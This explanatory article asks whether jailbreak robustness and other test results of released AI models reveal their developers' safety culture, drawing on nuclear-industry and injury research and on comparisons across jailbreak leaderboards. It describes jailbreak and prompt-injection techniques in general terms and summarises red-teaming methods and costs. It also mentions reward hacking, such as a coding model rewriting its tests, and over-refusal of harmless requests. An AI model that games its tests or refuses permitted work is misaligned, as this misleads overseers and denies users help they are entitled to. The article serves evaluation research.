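# What the safety of released AI models shows about their developers' safety culture

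## Safety culture and the safety of released models

Safety culture is the set of shared priorities and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as a launch date or a production target. The term comes from nuclear power, and researchers now apply it to the companies that build large AI models. Outsiders can seldom watch those companies at work, but they can test the released models and read what the companies publish about them. Whether the results are evidence of a developer's safety culture depends on how many other factors could produce them, and there are several.

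### A term from the nuclear industry

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its review of the 1986 Chernobyl accident and left its meaning open for some years. An advisory group then wrote what became the standard definition, published in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). It defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which establish that, as an overriding priority, "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their ...". Other definitions persist, and RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail safety body, lists several, including a businessmen's version from 1990, "the way we do things around here".

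The word "overriding" matters because almost everyone favours safety when it doesn't conflict with other goals. Many of the advisory group's suggested questions are therefore about cases where it does. Do staff follow procedures strictly when a quicker method is available? How often do production requirements interfere with scheduled training? Do managers defend a delay in restarting the plant?

The group also recognized that asking people directly about their attitudes would not be enough, because attitudes are intangible and any manager who read a description of a good safety culture would reply, "But this is what we do already". It proposed looking instead for tangible signs of these attitudes.

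Assessors have since turned that proposal into a routine. The IAEA's *Performing safety culture self-assessments* (2016) describes five methods, which are document reviews, questionnaires, observation of people at work, focus groups and staff interviews. It advises using several independently, because each gives a partial view and a team that relies on one will mistake that method's quirks for features of the culture. A typical team has 8 to 12 members, including at least one specialist in safety culture. The team first describes what it finds without judging it, then compares it with the IAEA's list of the features of a strong culture. The IAEA also sends international experts to inspect plants. For *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture*, researchers spent six years on surveys, interviews with managers and focus groups across American organisations.

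To show that they have measured the right thing, the assessors still need an outcome criterion, a later, observable result they can check their measure of culture against. If a survey measures culture correctly, a plant it rates above another should go on to have fewer safety problems.

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, tested whether the two were related across almost the whole American nuclear power industry. Serious accidents are too rare to be used to compare plants, so they used lesser events, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns, inspectors' findings and safety complaints to the regulator. In summer 2010 they invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site to answer a survey, and received 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites. They averaged the answers to 60 questions into a culture score for each site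 and compared the scores with eleven performance indicators.

Sites with higher culture scores did significantly better on six of the eleven indicators in the same year and on seven in the next. The culture score correlated most strongly with an index of chemical impurities in plant systems in 2011 (−0.45). Its correlation with unplanned shutdowns was −0.37 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that each pair of measures has in common, roughly 20, 14 and 7 percent. The culture score had no significant relation to the rate of industrial injuries in either year. The link between culture and performance looks real but modest, and other factors must account for most of the differences between plants' records.

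### Why AI companies are harder to assess

Several researchers want to apply the nuclear methods to AI. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argued that AI developers without a strong safety culture could suffer catastrophic accidents, for instance by neglecting safety research or suppressing internal concerns. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) suggested that regulators could require developers to do well on independent safety culture assessments modelled on the IAEA's site visits, interviews and surveys. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), other researchers think audits of developers' safety culture should be common practice.

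Morrow and colleagues could draw names at random from staff lists and ask senior managers to encourage participation. Outsiders rarely get such access to an AI company, so they rely on its published documents, which can reveal little about its safety culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies for managing severe risks, gave xAI 50 percent for risk culture, crediting its framework as the only one to mention surveys of employees. The passage it quotes, however, concerns employees' views and projections of future developments in AI, such as capability gains and benchmark results. Such a survey could help with planning, but it would reveal almost nothing about what happens at xAI when safety conflicts with a deadline.

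Even when researchers have access to staff, the staff know which answers are wanted. In the nuclear survey, items about personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", drew the strongest agreement, averaging 6.54 on a seven-point scale. They were also among the least informative, since Morrow and colleagues found no significant correlation between that part of the survey and most of the performance indicators. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, reports that a specialised safety culture scale failed to distinguish between groups at a plant that the researchers would have expected to differ. Employees of AI companies are presumably at least as aware of which answers are wanted, given the loud public argument about AI risk.

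There are also few outcomes to compare, because AI companies have had incidents but no series of catastrophes. Nuclear power has a milder form of this problem, because the American regulator collects data every year on minor events at every plant, using common definitions. No equivalent record covers all AI developers on the same terms.

Testing released models seems to avoid all three obstacles. A tester can put the same questions to every developer's model, usually without the developer's cooperation, and repeat the test at each release. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, keeps a leaderboard of such results. The IAEA applied similar reasoning to nuclear power in 1991. It held that a plant's safety performance reflects its safety culture in the long term, and it judged the firms that design and build nuclear equipment largely by the quality of their products. An AI developer is more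 like those firms than like a power station, although it usually also operates what it builds.

The precedent applies only "in the long term", whereas a test of one model at one release covers a single point in time. In its later guide, the IAEA also calls it a mistake to treat assessment results as a report card for comparison with others, because it regards each organisation's culture as unique. Ranking AI companies by safety culture would be a comparison of this kind.

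### From trained model to product

People who test a released model are usually testing a product with several layers, and the result may reflect any of them.

The developer first trains a neural network on an enormous amount of text until it can predict what comes next well. At this stage the model will continue a dangerous text about as readily as a harmless one. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and give useful answers. People or other models score its answers, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. Mistakes in this training directly affect how the model behaves. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how OpenAI researchers, while tidying up code, accidentally reversed the sign of the score for a model they meant to make helpful and uplifting. Nobody stopped the run overnight, and the model produced hateful and sexually explicit text.

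Next, or at the same time, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples and rewarding it for declining them. The model may still comply with some harmful requests if it gets too little of this training, while too much causes over-refusal, in which it refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, it might refuse to tell a novelist how a poisoning in a chapter could go undetected. Before release, staff or contractors usually attack the model to find weaknesses, which is called red teaming, and try to fix the ones they find.

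The developer can add filters to the finished model. These are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check the user's input and the model's reply before it is sent, and can block either one. The developer may also monitor use of the product, with software and staff looking for signs of abuse and suspending accounts. Refusal training, filters and monitoring make up the safeguards.

Two models may therefore get the same score for different reasons. One may have learned to refuse reliably, while the other complies with nearly everything but sits behind a good filter. Testing a model through the company's own chat application covers all the layers, while testing it through the programmers' interface may cover fewer. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer's filters and monitoring don't apply to private copies. For example, a user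 with modest skill can retrain a copy of one of Meta's Llama models so that it no longer refuses.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) raises a deeper objection to inferring safety from any of these layers. It argues that test scores describe a component, whereas safety belongs to the whole system of people, incentives and technology in which the component works. It holds that good scores are necessary for responsible design but do not establish safety, and that disasters have happened while every part worked as its designers intended. The paper also warns against treating culture as something a company can install. The objection is strongest against the claim that a well-behaved model proves a safe company. It does not refute the weaker claim that the model's behaviour is one clue among others.

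### What outsiders can observe

Three traits of released models are the main candidates for an outcome criterion.

Robustness to attack is the aspect of model safety that testers can most easily quantify. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a user might put a forbidden request inside a fictional story and get an answer that the plain request would not have produced. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour, so 12 successes in 200 attempts make a rate of 6 percent. The rate depends on the attackers as well as the model, so rates from testers with different skill or patience are not comparable. Prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, through hostile instructions hidden in material that the agent reads while working. A user might ask an agent to summarise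 a web page, and a hidden line on the page might get it to forward the user's emails.

Misalignment findings are documented cases of a model acting against its developer's or user's intentions during ordinary use or testing, with no attacker involved. A common type is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model that has to make a faulty program pass its tests rewrites the tests. The number of such findings is hard to interpret because a developer that searches harder will find more.

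A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 in 2023. The card's completeness is a trait of the model's documentation. Readers can check whether the card covers the dangers it should and describes the tests in enough detail to judge them. But the developer writes the card, so relying on it has some of the same problems as asking managers about their own culture.

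Wasil and colleagues class a model's behaviour as technical evidence and safety culture as operational evidence, and describe how a regulator might ask for both. They do not use model behaviour as a proxy for safety culture. Inferring a developer's safety culture from how its models behave requires a separate causal argument.

### Two explanations for the same score

Suppose that one company's model resists nearly every jailbreak and a rival's can be jailbroken within minutes. People who attribute the difference to safety culture point to the trade-offs that safeguards require. Red teaming takes staff away from other work, filters use computing power on every exchange, fixing a late discovery can delay a launch, and over-refusal annoys paying customers. A company that accepts those trade-offs has shown something about its priorities. The IAEA similarly expected nuclear operators to provide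 enough money and staff for safety work to be done without undue haste, and it included the backlog of pending work orders among its safety indicators. A model's continued vulnerability to an old and widely known attack looks rather like an item on that backlog. Kroll and colleagues, despite their doubts about test scores, describe comparable pressures on safety work in AI development, where companies reward releases and growth and safety reviewers lack a veto.

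Sceptics answer that the same gap could open between two companies with identical priorities. A more capable model may be better at recognising a disguised harmful request. A rich company can afford filters that are too expensive for a small one. A firm that sells to banks needs a product that resists manipulation, even if nobody there cares about wider dangers, and a firm that gives its model away cannot filter other people's copies. Each of these is a confound, meaning it could produce the same result as a strong or weak safety culture. Hendrycks and colleagues touch on the first, model capability, when they list among the failings of AI organisations a lack of understanding of how to improve safety faster than general capability. Their concern makes sense only if a developer can make a model safer and more capable at once, and so get credit for safety while pursuing capability.

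Both explanations can be partly true, and money plays a part in each, because a company needs enough of it to buy good filters and must also decide to spend it on them. Separating the explanations would require comparing two developers with equal ability, equal budgets and the same product but different priorities, which nobody can arrange in practice. Their models should differ noticeably under attack if robustness reflects choices about investment, and perform about the same if it reflects ability, money and product. Morrow and colleagues had an easier comparison to make because all 63 of their sites generated electricity from nuclear reactors under a single regulator, whereas AI developers differ on nearly everything that could affect the score.

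## When a model's test results count as evidence about its developer

Inferring a developer's safety culture from its model's test score requires reasoning backwards through a chain of causes. A company's priorities affect its decisions, which determine how much time, money and testing go into safety. That work changes the model and the filters around it. Other causes also affect the score along the way.

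### The steps from culture to score

Suppose a developer's red team finds a universal jailbreak, a reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain, three weeks before a launch. Managers can postpone the launch, add a hasty filter or ship as planned, and a strong safety culture makes them more likely to postpone. If they do, engineers retrain the model and testers attack it again. An outsider who tries the same attack some months later gets a refusal but doesn't know about the internal debate that led to it.

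Psychologists who study workplace accidents use a similar model. They usually measure safety climate, meaning employees' perceptions of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices, which is close enough to safety culture that many researchers use the terms interchangeably. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, proposed that climate affects how much employees know about working safely and how motivated they are to do it, which in turn affect behaviour and then accidents. They expected causes further back in this chain to have weaker links to behaviour, and even weaker links to accidents. A developer's safety culture is also far back in the chain of causes that leads to an AI model's test score.

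Much of the evidence that culture affects decisions comes from disasters. In a review chapter on safety climate, Griffin and Curcuruto note that reviews of major accidents consistently find features of management that contributed to them. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Boeing, which under business pressure suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence. But the subsystem worked differently in the airliner in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Because inquiries like these begin after an accident, they miss any company that made similar decisions without having one.

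Capability, budget, product purpose, release mode and the choice of test can all change an AI model's score while the developer's priorities stay the same. Cisco's security researchers attacked 15 closed models from five developers, first with about 30,000 single prompts and then with nearly 7,000 attacks that continued over several turns of conversation. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models did best on single prompts, with attack success rates in the low single digits, but their rates rose to between 11 and 16 percent in the longer conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did rather poorly on single prompts but had the lowest rate in the conversations, about 8 percent. Ranking Anthropic and Amazon by these scores would therefore give a different order for single prompts than for conversations.

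A single setting can matter even more. The multi-turn attacks succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 88 percent of the time with its reasoning mode off, and roughly half as often with it on. Both figures come from the same company, with the same culture. But Help Net Security also reports that reasoning was off by default. xAI chose that default, so even this gap may be some evidence of its priorities.

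### How far one result should move an opinion

The weight of a test result as evidence depends on how much more often it occurs among developers with a strong safety culture than among those with a weak one. In a hypothetical example, 80 percent of strong-culture developers and 40 percent of weak-culture developers release robust models. If there are 100 developers of each kind, they release 120 robust models, 80 of them from the strong-culture group. An observer who initially thought a developer equally likely to belong to either group should therefore put the chance of a strong culture at 80 in 120, or 67 percent, after learning that its model is robust.

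Statisticians call the ratio of the two rates, here 80/40 = 2, the likelihood ratio. The general rule is:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

If big customers refuse to buy any model that fails a standard jailbreak test, nearly every developer fixes its model, and the invented rates become 90 percent for strong cultures and 80 percent for weak ones. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.125, so a robust model raises the probability of a strong culture only from 50 to 53 percent. The models are better than before, but their scores are now weak evidence about their developers' safety culture.

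Failing the test is still informative in that market, where 10 percent of strong-culture developers and 20 percent of weak-culture ones fail. A failure lowers the chance that a developer has a strong culture from 50 to 33 percent. An easy test that most developers pass is therefore better at identifying weak cultures than strong ones. FAR.AI published a test of this kind with its leaderboard. The test is a minimum standard that covers attacks already publicly documented. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the standard deliberately modest and says that meeting it does not make a model secure.

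Further results can be combined in the same way, but only if they are independent. In the first invented case, two independent tests with a ratio of 2 each would give a combined ratio of 4, which raises a probability of 50 percent to 80 percent. Two jailbreak tests that run into the same input filter mostly measure the filter twice. A jailbreak test and a check on the system card would be closer to independent.

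The likelihood ratio can be high even if culture does not cause robustness. If richer companies tended to have stronger cultures, robust models would be evidence of strong cultures even if money alone caused the robustness. But an observer who already knew each company's budget would then learn nothing more about its culture from the score. It is therefore important to know how much of a model's robustness money can explain.

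### Money as a cause and as a choice

A company's total resources are a confound, but the share it devotes to safety is not, because dividing up a budget is one of the main ways a company acts on its priorities.

Suppose one company spends $200 million a year and another spends $20 billion, and each puts $20 million into safeguards. That is 10 percent of the smaller budget and 0.1 percent of the larger. If the money buys the same protection at both, their models get the same score, even though the smaller company devotes a hundred times as large a share of its budget to safeguards. Adjusting for total budget reveals this difference in priority, because the smaller company's model is much more robust than its budget would predict. Adjusting for safety spending does not, because both companies spent the same amount and got the same protection.

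Adjusting a model's score for its developer's safety budget removes one of the main routes by which culture affects the score. Statisticians call this controlling for a mediator. The adjusted score still reflects skill, luck and the parts of culture that require no spending, such as whether managers listen to a tester with bad news. Adjusting for a stand-in for the safety budget, such as the number of safety staff, creates the same problem. It is better to adjust for the developer's total resources, though even these are not entirely separate from culture, because a company that delays its launches may earn less, and one with a reputation for caution may attract certain customers.

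The cost of good safeguards also matters, because even a company with little money has little excuse for omitting cheap ones. Anthropic has published figures for its constitutional classifiers, filters trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledged that the prototype, which withstood thousands of hours of attack, refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. An updated version still raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and refused a further 0.38 percent of harmless queries, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

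In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then tried to reduce the compute the filters use. Their baseline was a rebuilt version of the earlier system, with one filter for the user's input and another for the model's output. They first replaced these with a single filter that reads both sides of the exchange. Next they added a filter that uses less compute, which screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the filter that uses more. The final design uses a probe for the screening, a tiny classifier that reuses numbers the model already computed while writing its answer.

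| System | Computing cost of the filters (baseline = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt earlier system | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Single filter for both sides | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then expensive one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive filter | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final design adds about 1 percent more computing when applied to the traffic of its Claude Opus 4 model. The reduction in extra computing is large, but the other gains need some care. Anthropic advertises a fall in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but the rebuilt baseline was already down to 0.073 percent, so the new design accounts for little of the fall. The low rate of serious weaknesses in the last row rests on a single discovery in about 198,000 attempts. At the baseline's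 rate, testers would have expected three to four, and chance could produce a gap of that size. Anthropic also ran these tests on its own product.

When this kind of protection took nearly a quarter more computing power, a company that cared little about misuse had a good reason to go without it, so having the filters was fairly strong evidence that a company made preventing misuse a priority. Now that the figure is about 1 percent, having them is weaker evidence, and a large company without comparable protection has less of an excuse.

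Running costs don't include the cost of development, however. Cunningham and colleagues were a team of more than two dozen, and the final round of testing alone took over 1,700 hours. A small company would struggle to repeat that work, although it can now read how Anthropic did it.

Total resources don't explain which developers have the most robust models. Google is among the richest companies in the world and xAI is also well funded, yet FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for a model from each company for under $300 apiece, while the same search failed against models from Anthropic and OpenAI. FAR.AI describes the weaknesses as preventable with existing engineering. Cunningham and colleagues thank FAR.AI for attacking versions of their safeguards, so Anthropic may have had a chance to fix the kinds of weakness that FAR.AI's testers look for. A developer's culture could influence whether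 it lets outsiders attack a product before a public ranking.

Google's results in other tests are mixed. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether new models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, an improvement on their earlier models, while Google's had become worse. A tracker from the security company Gray Swan, reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first for resistance to prompt injection, with an attack success rate of 2.3 percent. In the same tracker, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a reward hacking rate of 62.8 percent. The two models belong to different product lines, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that Google can make a model robust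 when it works on the problem.

Lack of money is therefore a poor explanation for Google's weak results. The remaining explanations include priorities, product strategy, a stronger dislike of over-refusal and differences in technical approach. Comparisons among rich companies do not show whether a company with little money could do as well, so a small developer's weak results could still plausibly be due to its budget.

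### What injury research suggests about the strength of the link

Nobody knows the likelihood ratio for AI developers. Research in other industries is a starting point, because psychologists have compared safety climate with accident records for decades, and several meta-analyses have pooled the results.

Christian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between a work group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries, based on 13 sets of results covering 421 groups. The correlation between an individual's view of the climate and accidents was only −0.14. One likely reason for the difference is that averaging over a group cancels out personal quirks. Climate was more closely related to safe behaviour, at about 0.5 for both groups and individuals, which fits their idea that the relationship weakens for outcomes further along the chain, such as accidents. But 92 percent of the safety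 measures at the individual level were self-reports, and people who rate their company favourably may also rate their own conduct favourably.

For groups, the correlation was −0.42 when the injury figures came from medical or official records and −0.21 when they came from the workers. The second figure rests on only two studies, so the difference is uncertain. Still, the results are mildly encouraging for the use of outside tests, because the link between culture and injuries did not depend on the same people reporting both.

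Most of this research typically surveys employees about safety climate and compares their answers with injuries that have already happened. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, argued that such studies measure the effect of injuries on climate, because workers who have watched colleagues get hurt will think less of the company's safety practices. They separated these studies from those that measured climate before injuries. Organisational climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of −0.24, and injuries predicted later organisational climate at −0.29.

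Beus and colleagues concluded that injuries predict climate better than climate predicts injuries. The evidence for this is thin, since the two figures rest on 11 and 10 sets of results and their margins of error overlap almost entirely. Sharon Clarke found the opposite order in an earlier meta-analysis that combined individuals and groups, with −0.33 for climate before injuries and −0.22 for injuries before climate. Influence probably runs in both directions, and researchers who ignore the order of events can mistake one direction for the other.

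The averages also hide a lot of variation. Beus and colleagues estimated that the correlation between climate and later injuries could range from −0.65 to +0.18 depending on the setting, so in some workplaces climate may not predict injuries at all. The link was weaker in studies that counted injuries over longer periods, perhaps because climates change and other events intervene. Of the parts of climate, perceived management commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor.

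Researchers still treat the link as established. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) calls climate "a robust predictor of safety outcomes", but it cites these same two meta-analyses among its support, so it is not separate confirmation. Morrow and colleagues found correlations in the same range between safety culture and unplanned shutdowns at American nuclear plants.

These correlations can be converted into likelihood ratios by splitting organisations into a better and a worse half on climate, and again on injuries, and assuming that both measures are normally distributed. With a correlation of 0.24 in size, an organisation in the better half for injuries has a 58 percent chance of being in the better half for climate, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. With 0.39, the chance is 63 percent and the ratio is about 1.7. Both ratios are slightly too high because the meta-analyses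 corrected their correlations for measurement error. The ratio of 2 in the first invented example would need a correlation of about 0.5.

There are reasons to expect a closer link for AI developers. Whether a worker falls off a ladder is partly luck, but a tester can attack a model thousands of times, so chance hardly affects the result. An official audit that Beus and colleagues mention suggested that up to two thirds of American workplace injuries go unreported, but a developer can't hide failures in this way when an outside tester finds them. Safeguards also depend heavily on a few management decisions, and management commitment was the part of safety climate that best predicted injuries.

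Other considerations suggest a weaker correlation. Many of the injury studies compared groups within one company or industry, which held constant much that differs between AI developers. A jailbreak test also covers only one kind of safety, and a company could neglect misuse but take great care over other risks. For a single test, a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 seems a reasonable guess, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to between 56 and 63 percent. Several tests of different kinds could justify more confidence, as could a test whose results customers don't care about.

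Checking that guess directly would be difficult because there are so few developers. A study needs about 50 organisations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.39 at the usual level of statistical significance. Cisco tested 15 models, but they came from five companies, and culture is a trait of the company, not of each model. With a sample of five, a correlation would have to exceed 0.87 to be significant.

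A model's failures can change its developer's safety culture, just as injuries can change a workplace's safety climate. A humiliating public jailbreak might lead a company to hire more safety staff and give them more authority, so that culture improves shortly after a bad score. It might equally convince employees that management never took the problem seriously. A researcher who surveyed staff after the results came out would have trouble telling either reaction from the priorities that had shaped the model. To avoid this, researchers would have to survey staff while the company was still building the model, and test the model soon after release.

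## Jailbreak tests run on several developers' models

To compare developers fairly, a tester must run the same attacks on every model at about the same time and judge all the answers the same way. FAR.AI came close to this in the summer of 2026, when it attacked the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI for its AI Security Leaderboard. Other testers have timed how long experts take to find a jailbreak, held a public competition, or attacked models over long conversations. Their results broadly agree on which developers' models are more robust, but they also depend heavily on the domain and the type of attack.

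### The same 1,500 attacks on four models

Timm, Struppek and colleagues' *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) started with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyberattacks. Half are technical requests, reviewed by outside specialists, that would be dangerous to answer whatever the user's reason for asking. The other half are simpler but state a plainly harmful aim.

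The team then collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums, and built software to combine them. More than 100 million combinations are possible. The software picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand. FAR.AI ran all 1,500 against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through each model's API, where the developers' filters could also intervene.

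Trying every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the team tested in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it succeeded on half of those, they tried it on all 72 requests in that domain. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak for a model if it cleared the 75 percent threshold on the full set in at least one domain.

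The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's attacks added 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini, bringing the totals to the 448 and 249 reported in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The totals depend on how many attacks of each kind FAR.AI chose to run, so the proportions are easier to interpret. For Grok 4.5, about 6 percent of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 percent of the red-teamer's attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the proportions were about 2 percent and 46 percent. The combinations of model and domain that did badly against random attacks also did badly against the red-teamer's (a rank correlation of 0.93), so the red-teamer was mostly exploiting the same weak points more efficiently.

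FAR.AI also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a usable answer at least once to 15 of the 180 technical requests, seven of them radiological or nuclear. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so for one, and Claude Fable 5 for none. When FAR.AI asked the models to classify the requests, all four labelled nearly every one harmful. Grok's failures on plain requests therefore have little to do with failing to recognise harm, although disguised requests may be harder to recognise.

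### What the dollar figures mean

FAR.AI's main measure is the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search, about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each average is the total cost of the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that the whole search cost roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and wouldn't pay to test a bad one thoroughly. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries random attacks one at a time on eight requests, drops any that fail on more than half, and confirms the survivors on about a hundred. Roughly,

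cost = price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

They raise the estimate when the successful attacks are nearly identical, because the model then has fewer separate weaknesses for an attacker to find. By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206 in the four domains where random search found any, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581.

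The choice of method changes the order of the domains but not the order of the models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok in cyber, its weakest domain. In the second estimate, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four weak domains, at $206. FAR.AI also claims in the announcement that $58 was enough to get harmful information out of Grok in every domain. The full results don't support this, because $58 is the average cost of an attack that clears the bar in at least one domain, and no attack cleared it for Grok 4.5 in biology.

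FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not divide spending by the number of successes and used a standard statistical rule instead. If a pool of attacks like this one would contain three or more universal jailbreaks on average, the chance of finding none is at most about 5 percent. FAR.AI therefore assumed three and calculated that an attacker would have to spend about $14,200 to find one.

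That figure is a lower bound. The true cost could be $15,000 or $10 million, and if no attack of this kind works, no amount of money would be enough. The bound also depends on how long FAR.AI searched, so twice as many failed attacks would have roughly doubled it without any change to the models. In biology the bound is $14,200 for all four models, including Grok 4.5, so it can't be used to rank models that withstood the search. The hundredfold gap that FAR.AI advertises applies to Grok. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap to the two strongest models is at least 51-fold.

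Even the figures for Grok and Gemini leave out part of the cost of a jailbreak, because they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which took a team of specialists to build. They also depend on what the developer charges for using the model. If a developer halved its prices, its model would look half as expensive to jailbreak, though its safeguards had not changed. Timm and colleagues recommend using the costs only as a relative measure of difficulty.

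### Grading errors and missing attacks

FAR.AI used three automated graders built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One scored how fully an answer complied, another whether it was relevant, and the third how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack counted as successful only if all three scores were high enough. To check the graders, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand and reviewed the disagreements without knowing the graders' results.

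| Model checked | Failed attacks wrongly counted as successes | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 | none in the sample |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 | none in the sample |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 (4.6%) | 21 of 85 (24.7%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 (3.0%) | 37 of 161 (23.0%) |

Of the models in this check, only Gemini 3.1 Pro is among the four in the headline comparison, because the team ran the check before it tested the newer models. The graders missed about the same share of successes for Gemini and Grok, so their errors shouldn't distort that comparison much. Their miss rate for Claude and GPT models is unknown, because the 200 answers from those models contained no real successes. But if the graders had been missing many successes, the human labellers should have found a few.

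The missed successes also make the 75 percent bar harder to reach. If the graders miss 24 percent of successes at random, an attack has to work on about 98 percent of requests to score 75. In biology they missed 33 percent, so an attack that worked every time would score only about 67 and fail to qualify. The errors can't be that evenly spread, because FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding none for Grok 4.5 in biology is weaker evidence of robustness than it would be in cyber, where the graders missed only 11 percent.

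The graders also didn't check whether the answers were correct. FAR.AI argues that capable models now lose little ability when jailbroken, and that any loss would be too small to change the comparison, but it plans to measure the loss in later editions.

A larger omission is adaptive attacks, which repeatedly query a model and adjust to its replies. FAR.AI left them out because running a separate search for each of hundreds of requests would have cost too much. It says these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The results therefore probably overstate the robustness of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol more than that of the other two models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone has since found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

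Another test does support FAR.AI's result at the extremes. In August 2026, F5 Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, gave Claude Fable 5 a security score of 98.01 and Grok 4.5 a score of 45.20, the lowest on its leaderboard. But a developer's position can change quickly. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, with a score of 93.31. OpenAI has also replaced its model and describes the new one, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

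### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, often together with their developers. Its experts can adapt their attacks as they go, and it measures a model's robustness by how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), they had found one for every system they had tested.

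In tests of biological misuse, AISI's experts jailbroke one leading model in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. Another, released six months later, took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI doesn't name the models, so these results can't be attributed to particular developers.

Xander Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, that some developers' recent models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others' took about five hours. But a single model that took five hours in biology took about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. In these examples, the time varied tenfold between developers and 30-fold between domains. Ranking developers on a mixture of requests would give very different results from ranking them on biology alone.

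Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on the skill of a few people and on how soon they happen to try the right idea. Those people also get better with practice, which makes later models look weaker than they are. His figures are also illustrations, and there is no published list of times for every model. Their advantage over FAR.AI's figures is that they come from people who change their approach when a model refuses, as a determined attacker would.

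AISI also compared models' robustness in a competition, described below, with their general ability, measured by scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R squared = 0.097). AISI concludes that more capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards.

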